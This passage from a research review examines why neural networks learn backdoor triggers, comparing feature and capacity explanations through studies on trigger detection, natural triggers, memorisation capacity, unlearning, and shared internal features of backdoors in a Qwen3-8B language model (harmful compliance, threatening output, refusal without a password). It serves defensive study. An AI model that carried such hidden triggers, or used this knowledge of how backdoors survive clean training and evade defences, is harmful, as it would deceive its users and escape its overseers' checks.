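Average attack success fell from 97.73% to 7.69% across all ten attacks on CIFAR-10, from 99.38% to 7.27% across five on the traffic signs, and from 99.63% to 6.00% across four on the ImageNet subset. The most resistant attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 29.81% of the time. It combines two ordinary images, so its trigger consists of real objects. The gains in clean accuracy are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues trained the defended networks, but not the undefended ones, on randomly cropped and flipped images.

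The unlearning step is good evidence that the poisoned examples share a rule. Raising the loss on 500 stamped images also changed the network's output on stamped images that were not in its training data, which wouldn't happen if the network had stored each poisoned example separately. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the same 500 images and retrained from scratch, attack success stayed at 100%, because the other 4,500 were enough to teach the rule again.

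The method has to choose 500 images even if the dataset contains no poison. Li and colleagues found that this reduced clean accuracy only slightly on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, from 89.12% without the defence to 88.41% with it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, report a far larger drop, from 91.19% to 70.35%. They point out that defences of this kind inevitably treat some clean examples as poisoned. On clean data, the examples with the lowest loss are just easy ones, and unlearning them removes something useful.

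### No general way to recognise a trigger

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this kind of mistake is unavoidable because, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. They support this with examples such as the pasted hats and the tennis ball, and with earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made networks classify them as deer. These examples aren't a formal proof, but it is hard to see what general test would reject a red square as evidence of "airplane" and accept antlers as evidence of "deer".

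If they are right, every defence depends on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, but researchers have designed attacks that avoid this. Some assume that the trigger is small, but it can be an object as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help a network to classify clean ones. This can fail in a clean-label attack, where an airplane image stamped with the trigger keeps its correct label and so can still help the network recognise airplanes.

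Other defences assume that the task needs only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. A defender can then train many networks on separate parts of the data and have them vote, so that a few poisoned examples affect only a few votes. But Khaddaj and colleagues note that many useful features are rare. A defence that ignores all rare features will also ignore those needed to recognise unusual dog breeds.

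### Searching for the strongest feature

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, compared with other features that appear in the same number of examples. To define strength, let *g*(*k*) be the average output on examples with a given feature when exactly *k* other training examples have it. The output here is the score for the example's label minus the highest score for any other label. As before, the strength is the effect of adding one more example:

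$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

They justify the assumption by arguing that a successful attack has to change the output a great deal. The network should rarely give triggered inputs the attacker's label when trained on none of the poisoned examples, and should usually do so when trained on all of them. The output must therefore rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to prefer the planted one.

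A defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so Khaddaj and colleagues first estimate how every training example affects every other. As in the red-square experiment, this means training 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data, which takes about a day on 16 graphics processors. For each example *z*, they then fit a weight *w* to every training example *j*, so that adding up the weights of the examples in a random half approximately predicts the output on *z*. If *F* is the set of *p* examples with a feature and *n* is the size of the training set, the feature's strength is approximately

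$$\frac1p\sum_{z\in F}\Big(\frac1p\sum_{j\in F}w_{zj}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j\notin F}w_{zj}\Big)$$

The strength of a feature is the average effect that examples with the feature have on one another, minus the average effect that all other examples have on them. For example, if adding an image stamped with a red square raises the output on other stamped images by 0.02 on average, and adding an unstamped image raises it by 0.001 on average, the strength of the red square is 0.019.

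To find the poisoned examples, we now need to find the group with the highest value of this formula. An exact search would take too long, so Khaddaj and colleagues start from a random group and swap examples in and out as long as the value rises. They do this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120, and give high scores to examples that often end up in the final group. They then delete the 10% of examples with the highest scores and retrain.

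The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The detection score is the chance that a random poisoned example ranks above a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. In the "altered" clean-label attacks, the attacker also distorts the images to make their real features less useful.

| Attack | Poison fraction | Detection score | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, after deletion |
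|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled, trigger A | 1.5% | 94.3% | 87.94% | 0.81% |
| Relabelled, trigger A | 5% | 92.3% | 96.38% | 1.44% |
| Relabelled, trigger B | 1.5% | 74.4% | 50.49% | 1.18% |
| Relabelled, trigger B | 5% | 80.2% | 99.21% | 2.30% |
| Clean-label, altered | 1.5% | 93.4% | 15.66% | 0.92% |
| Clean-label, altered | 5% | 93.2% | 58.57% | 0.77% |
| Clean-label, unaltered | 5% | 91.1% | 26.09% | 3.56% |
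| Clean-label, unaltered | 10% | 95.5% | 50.62% | 3.42% |

The defence deletes many clean images along with the poisoned ones. In a 1.5% attack, at most 750 of the 5,000 deleted images are poisoned. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older defence, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help with clean ones, did about as well on the first six attacks. It did worse on the two unaltered clean-label attacks, leaving attack success at 9.90% and 26.07%.

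The assumption failed in one case, the 5% attack with trigger A. The justification shows that the output must rise steeply somewhere, but the method measures the slope only near the number of poisoned examples in a typical random subset. In this attack, a random half of the data holds about 1,250 poisoned images, and a few more or fewer made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Even when the formula used the true set of poisoned examples, its scores separated poisoned from clean images only 60.9% of the time. Using 30% of the data instead of half raised this to 99.34%, and the table shows the results after that change. A defender who didn't know about the attack might not realise that smaller subsets were necessary.

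These results support the feature explanation because the poisoned examples strengthen one another's effect on the network, as examples of a shared feature should. But the method measures only inputs and outputs, so it can't show whether the network stores the shared rule in neurons that the task doesn't need.

### Triggers that nobody planted

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues looked for triggers in models trained on unpoisoned data. They downloaded 56 models, including 40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers, and used optimisation to search for a fixed change that would make a model give a chosen label to most inputs. A penalty kept the change small enough that a person would still recognise the original input. They found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model.

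In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image produced the chosen label on 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped a sentiment model's classification of about 90% of film reviews.

The triggers seem to come mainly from the data. Tao and colleagues optimised some triggers on three networks, then tested them on networks with other architectures trained on the same dataset. Most still worked more than 70% of the time. Changing the training settings, such as the number of epochs or the weight decay, usually made only a limited difference.

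Their results also allow a rough check on the effect of network size. The table shows the highest success rate they found for a small patch on each of several CIFAR-10 networks, after trying five or six target labels.

| Smaller network | Success rate | Larger network of the same family | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 94.39% | VGG-19 | 91.89% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.99% | ResNet-50 | 90.91% |
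| ShuffleNet, standard width | 80.11% | ShuffleNet, double width | 81.00% |

Larger networks were not consistently more vulnerable to natural triggers. The comparison includes only one network of each kind, so small differences mean little, but a strong effect of surplus parameters would probably have been visible. Tao and colleagues suspected that some triggers exploit features that networks with more parameters tend to learn, because patches optimised on ResNets worked poorly on the two smallest VGG networks. However, those two networks had effective triggers of their own.

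Natural triggers also differ from planted ones. Fine-Pruning and Wu and Wang's method often work on planted backdoors but could hardly remove natural triggers. Tao and colleagues attribute this to natural triggers using features the model learned from normal data. If so, planted triggers may often add neurons that the task doesn't need, which is what the capacity explanation predicts. One kind of planted trigger, a slight warping of the image, had no good natural counterpart. The best natural versions worked only 31.50% of the time on average, so a network seems to learn this trigger only if an attacker teaches it.

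Training against small worst-case changes made networks less vulnerable to natural triggers but also less accurate. At the strongest setting, the search no longer found a patch small enough to count as a trigger, but the network's clean accuracy on ImageNet was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normal network. The patterns that make a network vulnerable may therefore be partly the same ones that make it accurate.

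### A decoy for the trigger

Zhu, Wang and colleagues offer a measure of a trigger's simplicity that depends less on how quickly networks learn it, which would be a circular criterion. They added a two-layer side branch from the input directly to the final classifier of a 16-layer image network, and trained both together on poisoned CIFAR-10. In the first few epochs, the side branch had a higher attack success rate than the main network but lower clean accuracy, so two layers were enough to detect the triggers but not to recognise the objects well.

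They turned this into a defence by letting the side branch learn the trigger and then deleting the branch. Attack success fell from 99.93% to zero for a simple patch and from 92.27% to 1.33% for the warping attack. On unpoisoned data, clean accuracy was 90.37%, compared with 91.19% without the defence.

Without extra penalties that force the side branch and the main network to make different predictions, the main network also learned the backdoors, and attack success still averaged 90.79% across five attacks. The side branch learns the trigger sooner, but this does not stop the main network from learning it too, because the trigger still predicts the label.

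The kind of trigger also mattered. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried seven incomplete versions of their defence. The attack that blended a pattern into the image failed completely in four of them, but the warping attack's success rate stayed above 82% in all seven. They suggest that a small branch struggles to form a stable rule for a complex trigger early on, and that the main network then takes over because it has greater learning capacity.

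### Triggers that are hard to learn

Backdoors that networks learn more slowly are a problem for any version of the feature explanation that requires early learning. Li and colleagues found that loss on poisoned examples fell more slowly under two attacks designed around a network's internal features. Pretraining can even cause a network to learn the backdoor after the main task, as in the text classifiers that shorter training partly protected. Faint triggers are also harder to learn than bold ones, an effect that Seddik and Seddik analyse mathematically for a single neuron.

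A supporter of the feature explanation can reply that features vary in difficulty. Networks learn some dog breeds late in training, and nobody concludes that those breeds aren't features. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the timing much weaker evidence. If the explanation is compatible with both early and late learning, the loss curves of Li and colleagues show that common triggers are easy to learn, but little about backdoors in general.

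Even a trigger's strength depends on how one measures it. *BAN* (2024) tried to split a network's final internal features into a part that supports the correct label and a remainder that carries the backdoor. This was easier for newer attacks, including image warping, than for a simple patch. Without a constraint on the split, almost all of the 8,192 feature values in the patch-backdoored network went to the part that supports the correct label. So a patch can be among the easiest triggers to learn but among the least prominent inside the trained network. A detector that relies on prominent features could miss the triggers that Li and colleagues' method catches most easily.

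### Whether both explanations can be true

A network can only use a feature as a shortcut if it can represent that feature. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have separated stars from moons by location. Adding parameters would not change this, because the limitation comes from the network's design. Cinà and colleagues' linear classifiers had a similar limitation and could not swap 7s and 1s with a single trigger.

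The weak form of the capacity explanation, that a network needs enough capacity to learn the trigger rule, is compatible with the feature explanation. Capacity determines which rules a network can learn, and the data and training procedure determine which of those it learns.

The shortcut view conflicts with the strong form of the over-parameterisation claim, which holds that networks are vulnerable because they have surplus capacity. If that were right, a network with just enough capacity for its task should resist backdoors. But if the trigger is a patch that two layers can detect, such a network would more likely learn the trigger and lose some accuracy on the task, much as the heavily pruned networks of Chen and colleagues did. The strong form is more likely to be right for a trigger as complex as image warping, because a network might run out of capacity for the trigger while it can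 still recognise most objects.

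## Memorised examples, backdoors and attempts to unlearn them

A network can also learn labels that it could not predict from any feature, such as the wrong label on one photograph of a frog. By Feldman's measure, a backdoor planted with hundreds of poisoned examples involves very little memorisation of this kind. But that measure depends only on the network's predictions, and a network might store a trigger rule in much the same way as a memorised label. If so, methods that find or delete memorised examples should also work on backdoors.

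### Where a network keeps wrong labels

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image networks on data in which 10% of the labels were wrong, then looked for the parts of each network that produced the wrong labels. Earlier studies had suggested the last few layers. To test this, they reset single layers of a trained network to their state before the network had learned most of the wrong labels. Resetting the last layers had little effect on the network's ability to reproduce the wrong labels.

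They also reset single layers to their random starting values and retrained them on only the correctly labelled images, keeping the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce those labels. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reports that in text classifiers, the layers that matter for memorisation depend on the task.

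Individual neurons were more informative. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled training images, Maini and colleagues switched off neurons one at a time until the network changed its answer. Each time, they chose the neuron that mattered most to that image compared with the rest of the data. (In convolutional layers, they switched off whole channels, each the output of one filter.) On average, it took 5.1 neurons to change the answer for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Switching off the neurons behind a mislabelled image also reduced accuracy on other images less. These neurons were scattered over many layers.

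Wu and Wang's pruning results for backdoors look similar: deleting about 5% of a network's neurons could disable a backdoor with little loss of performance. A small set of critical neurons can therefore occur with either stored examples or a learned rule.

The five neurons must each help with many images, though. With 10% wrong labels, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 mislabelled images, and giving each one its own five neurons would take about 25,000 neurons. ResNet-9, the small network used in this experiment, has far fewer channels than that. The combination of neurons probably identifies each image.

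Maini and colleagues then tried to force the network to store its memorised labels in known neurons. In their method, called example-tied dropout, some neurons in each layer are always active. Each training image also has a small set of neurons that are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researchers switched off all the neurons tied to particular images. The table shows accuracy before and after this step, with mislabelled images scored against their wrong labels.

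| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% to 3.1% | 99.9% to 90.8% | 79.3% to 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% to 0.1% | 100% to 99.2% | 99.0% to 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% to 1.4% | 99.9% to 95.8% | 89.5% to 89.6% |

Most of the correctly labelled images that the network now misclassified were unusual or ambiguous. Shrinking the network did not have the same effect, since an ordinary network with only 40% of its weights still fitted 99.8% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10.

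These datasets contained no backdoor, but the method suggests a useful test. If a network stored each poisoned example separately, switching off the tied neurons should remove the backdoor along with the wrong labels. If it learned one rule, every poisoned example would push the neurons that are always active towards detecting the trigger, so the backdoor should survive, as the feature explanation predicts.

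### How much a language model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation in bits. If a model gives a text a probability of *p*, a code based on that model needs −log₂ *p* bits to write the text down. A model that has memorised a text gives it a high probability and so needs fewer bits. But some texts are easy to predict without being memorised, so the method compares the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

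$$\text{memorised bits}=-\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)+\log_2\max\big\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\}$$

For example, if the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻¹⁵⁰, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the trained model's probability is no higher than the reference model's, the trained model has memorised none of the passage by this measure.

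Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can memorise by training models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. As the number of sequences grew, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off. Morris and colleagues took the highest total as the model's capacity.

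Capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits of computer memory, and 3.83 when each took up 32. The paper's overall estimate is about 3.6. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 random sequences.

Other experiments give different values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. For a LoRA adapter on a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, which may be too low because training was short. The value evidently depends on the model, the data and the training.

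### Room for 250 documents

At 3.6 bits per parameter, we can estimate how much of their training data the models of Souly and colleagues could have stored. The largest had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, including 250 poisoned documents with about 420,000 tokens in total. The figures below are calculated, not measured. They assume that an average token of ordinary text carries 3 bits that a good language model can't predict, and that a token of a poisoned document carries 17 bits, enough to choose at random from about 131,000 possible tokens. The 17 bits are probably too high.

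| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 2.2 billion bits | 46.8 billion bits |
| Ordinary training text | 36 billion bits | 780 billion bits |
| 250 poisoned documents | 7.1 million bits | 7.1 million bits |
| Poisoned documents as a share of capacity | 0.33% | 0.015% |

Both models could store only about 6% of their training text, but even the smaller one could have stored all 250 poisoned documents word for word in a third of one percent of its capacity. The trigger rule would take up far less space. At the same generous rate, a ten-token trigger phrase takes 170 bits, and an instruction to produce gibberish after it might take a few hundred more.

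The estimate applies a constant measured on models with at most 20 million parameters to a model 650 times as large. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value, because even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the poisoned documents would fill only 0.07% of the larger model's capacity. A model can therefore be much too small to memorise its training data and still have ample room for a backdoor.

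Either the documents or the rule would fit within the model's capacity, so the arithmetic can't show which form the backdoor took. Morris and colleagues' results on real text make the rule seem more likely. Their models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With larger datasets, they memorised less and became better at predicting new text. The paper mentions a theory that a model without room for every example has to share information between examples. If that is right, a model with too little storage should be more likely to learn a trigger as a rule, since a rule of a few hundred bits helps it predict all 250 documents, while storing one document helps only with that document.

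A related finding is that models trained on a large enough dataset completed passages from it no more often than passages they had not been trained on. A typical training document thus left little recoverable trace, whereas the 250 poisoned documents produced a behaviour that one phrase could reliably trigger.

### Why clean training may not remove a backdoor

After a backdoored model has been trained, its new owner may train it further on clean data. The three-coordinate example, in which *x*₃ is always zero in clean data, shows why this can fail. For *n* clean examples, the gradient of the loss with respect to the third weight is

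$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_3}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell'(y_i\,w\cdot x_i)\;y_i\,x_{i3}=0$$

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. Every term contains *x*₃, so every term is zero. However long clean training continues, the loss never changes *w*₃, and the backdoor stays as strong as it was.

Only weight decay reduces it. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each training step multiplies the weight by a constant:

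$$w_3\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_3$$

If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, the factor is 0.999, and the weight halves in about 693 steps. If the weights start at (1, 0, 1), *w*₃ is then 0.5. If clean data keep the first weight at 1, the trigger still works on practically every negative input, because it adds 1 to a score that is never below −1. It stops working altogether only when *w*₃ falls to 0.1, after about 2,300 steps. Fine-tuning often uses much lower learning rates. At η = 0.001, halving the weight would take about 69,000 steps.

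A little noise in *x*₃ barely helps the defender. In linear regression with squared error, independent noise with variance *s*² has the same effect on *w*₃ as adding *s*² to λ. If clean values of *x*₃ are spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, *s*² is about 0.00003, which is 300 times smaller than the weight decay in the example.

In real networks, changes in one layer alter the inputs to the next, so clean training can disturb a backdoor even without a direct gradient on it. This may have happened to the sunglasses backdoor in Liu and colleagues' face-recognition network.

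### Opposing gradients and orthogonal gradients

Clean data opposes the learning of a wrong label far more strongly when the image has no trigger. Maini and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the average gradients from mislabelled and correctly labelled images. This measure ranges from 1 for gradients that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. While the network was learning the wrong labels, the similarity was below −0.75 in every layer most of the time. The mislabelled images made up a tenth of the data, but their total gradient was about as large as that of the correctly labelled images.

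The three-coordinate example gives a similar contrast. Clean examples push the weights, on average, in the direction (1, 0, 0). A negative input (−0.5, 0.3, 0) with the wrong label +1 pushes them along (−0.5, 0.3, 0), which has a cosine of −0.86 with the clean direction. Adding the trigger changes the push to (−0.5, 0.3, 2), and the cosine is then only −0.24. The network can learn the attacker's label mostly by changing a weight that clean examples don't use.

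*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generalises this idea. According to the summary in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, it identifies gradients at right angles to those of the ordinary task as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. It also argues that a nearly perfect backdoor acts as an affine map, meaning a linear function plus a constant. In the three-coordinate example, the trigger adds 2*w*₃ to every score.

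These properties fit a learned rule better than a set of stored exceptions, because one linear function works for all triggered inputs, whereas unrelated wrong labels would each need their own correction. The properties also fit the weak capacity explanation, because a direction at right angles to the clean gradients is one that the ordinary task leaves free.

Backdoors vary in their orthogonality and linearity. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), citing the same work, reports that existing defences do particularly badly against attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. Clean training should have more effect on a backdoor that overlaps with the task, but many defences, such as pruning, try to separate the two, and overlap makes that harder.

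### When the defender knows all the poisoned examples

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Retraining from scratch without those data does this exactly, but takes a lot of computation for large models. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether eight methods that need less computation could remove the effects of poisoned training data. They gave each method all the poisoned examples, identified as such, and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

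One method, gradient descent, continued training on the remaining clean data, and a variant added random noise to each step. Gradient ascent raised the loss on the poisoned examples, and another method combined this with clean training. Two methods retrained or fine-tuned only the last layers. SCRUB trained a "student" copy of the model to selectively remove the influence of the poisoned examples. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrank the weights that mattered most to those examples.

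None of these methods consistently matched retraining, but most of the tests did not involve a backdoor. One kind of poison made a network misclassify particular test images without any trigger, another reduced its overall accuracy, and a third hid random noise in the training inputs to reveal whether those inputs still had an influence. The only backdoor was in GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, which learned to give film reviews the attacker's label if they contained a chosen word. The methods failed to remove it when 1.5% of the training data was poisoned.

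Further clean training worked quite well against the poison that lowered overall accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,250 poisoned images was 69.62% accurate. Ten epochs of clean training raised this to 86.69%, compared with 89.24% for retraining. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. Clean training usually failed against the poison aimed at particular images, even when overall accuracy was good.

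The zero-gradient argument can explain this difference. Poison that lowers accuracy makes the network misclassify clean images, so clean training has errors to correct. A backdoor or an attack on one image leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, so clean training has very little to correct.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler linear models. The first is that removing poison requires a larger change to the weights than removing the same number of random clean examples, so a limited amount of training may not be enough. The second is that the required change is nearly at right angles to the gradients from clean examples. They conclude that an unlearning method has to use gradients from the poisoned examples too.

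This can't be the whole explanation, because gradient ascent does use those gradients and still failed on GPT-2. In the three-coordinate example, it would lower *w*₃ as intended, but nothing would stop it at zero, and it would also change the first weight. Making good use of the poisoned examples evidently takes more care than reversing the training steps. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which raises the loss on isolated examples while continuing to train on the rest, did much better on image backdoors, but its unlearning step had twice the share of training time and it didn't have to match a retrained network.

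The failure isn't evidence that the network stored examples rather than learned a rule. Clean training would leave either intact if it lay at right angles to the clean gradients, and some methods failed even on poison that had no trigger. *MUBox* (2025), which compares unlearning methods and includes a test with 5,000 backdoored CIFAR-10 images, also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings.

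### When the defender knows only some of them

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied a more realistic case, which separates the two possibilities better. A developer who checks a random part of a large dataset will find only some of the poisoned examples. Goel and colleagues gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned examples, in steps of 10%. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor test, 500 images (1% of the training set) had a few white pixels in the corner and the attacker's label.

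For comparison, another dataset had no trigger, but half of the cats were labelled "dog" and half of the dogs were labelled "cat", so 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. No simple feature shows which cats are mislabelled, so the network must memorise them individually to fit them all.

When the developer retrained without the identified examples, accuracy on cats and dogs improved steadily as more of the swapped labels were found. But accuracy on triggered images did not improve until the developer had identified at least 80% of the poison. Even after 400 poisoned images were deleted, the remaining 100 could sustain the backdoor. Li and colleagues' deletion experiment had a similar result, and both suggest that the network had learned a rule.

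Most of the cheaper methods did badly on the backdoor too, partly because they continued to train on data that still contained the unidentified poison. SSD was the exception. It estimates how sensitive the loss is to each weight *j*, both on the identified examples and on the remaining data, and takes the ratio

$$r_j=\frac{\text{sensitivity on identified poisoned examples}}{\text{sensitivity on remaining training data}}$$

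If a weight's ratio is above a threshold, the method divides the weight by an amount proportional to the ratio, so the weights that matter mainly to the trigger shrink the most.

Given only 50 of the 500 poisoned images, SSD restored accuracy on triggered images. This is strong evidence for a shared rule, because changing the weights that mattered for those 50 images also stopped the network from responding to the trigger on test images. SSD did not help with the swapped labels.

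Goel and colleagues looked at the ratios to find out why. In the backdoored network, a few weights had extreme ratios, such as 800. With the swapped labels, the highest ratio was below 200, and no small group of weights stood out. The confusion between cats and dogs seemed to be spread through the network, while the backdoor depended heavily on a few weights.

This is compatible with Maini and colleagues' finding that a handful of neurons can determine the label of one mislabelled image. Different images may depend on different combinations of neurons, in which case the combined effect of thousands of images would be spread out. A backdoor can affect thousands of images through the same few weights. So if one image's label depends on a few neurons, that fits either memorisation or a rule, but if a whole set of poisoned images depends on the same few, that favours a rule.

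The capacity explanation also has some support, since some weights mattered far more to the poison than to everything else, though they weren't necessarily spare. SSD lowered accuracy on other test images by an average of 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Part of this loss came from the method, not from any overlap between the trigger and the task. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) modified SSD to cope better with extreme values and cut the average loss of accuracy in its tests from 5.68% to 1.41%.

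### Features that several backdoors share

If a model stored every backdoor separately, we would not expect different backdoors to share internal features. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for shared features using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a language model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

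Researchers tested three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it print a fixed threatening sentence, and the third made it refuse to work without a password. For each backdoor, they gave the same triggered prompts to the clean model and the backdoored version, and listed the ten features whose activity differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. With at least 60,000 features to choose from, random lists of ten would almost never overlap.

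Mahmoud and colleagues then tested the five features on backdoors they had not used to find those features. They suppressed a feature on prompts with the trigger to see whether the backdoor depended on it, and amplified it on prompts without the trigger to see whether it could produce the attacker's behaviour. The table gives the result for the most effective feature in each case.

| Backdoor | Reduction in attack success when suppressed | Attacker's behaviour on clean prompts when amplified |
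|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Harmful advice when the prompt names a country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

The shared mechanism is less uniform than these figures suggest. The most effective feature varied between backdoors, and some of the five features had no effect on some backdoors. For example, suppressing one feature completely removed the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. The effects were also much weaker when the attacker had edited the weights directly.

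Still, the results suggest that the backdoors partly rely on shared internal features, as a learned rule might, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each backdoor sits in its own unused part of the model. But the shared features may have more to do with producing the response than with detecting the trigger. Several of the backdoors make a model depart from what the user asked for, and the model may have a shared mechanism for this. Each backdoor could still have its own trigger detector, which amplifying a later feature would bypass. The overlap may also partly reflect changes that fine-tuning makes regardless of the training data.

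The method of attack can also determine where a backdoor is located. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor can exist entirely within a language model's built-in memory module while the rest of the model stays unchanged. A backdoor's location is therefore weak evidence about whether training on poisoned data would have put it there.
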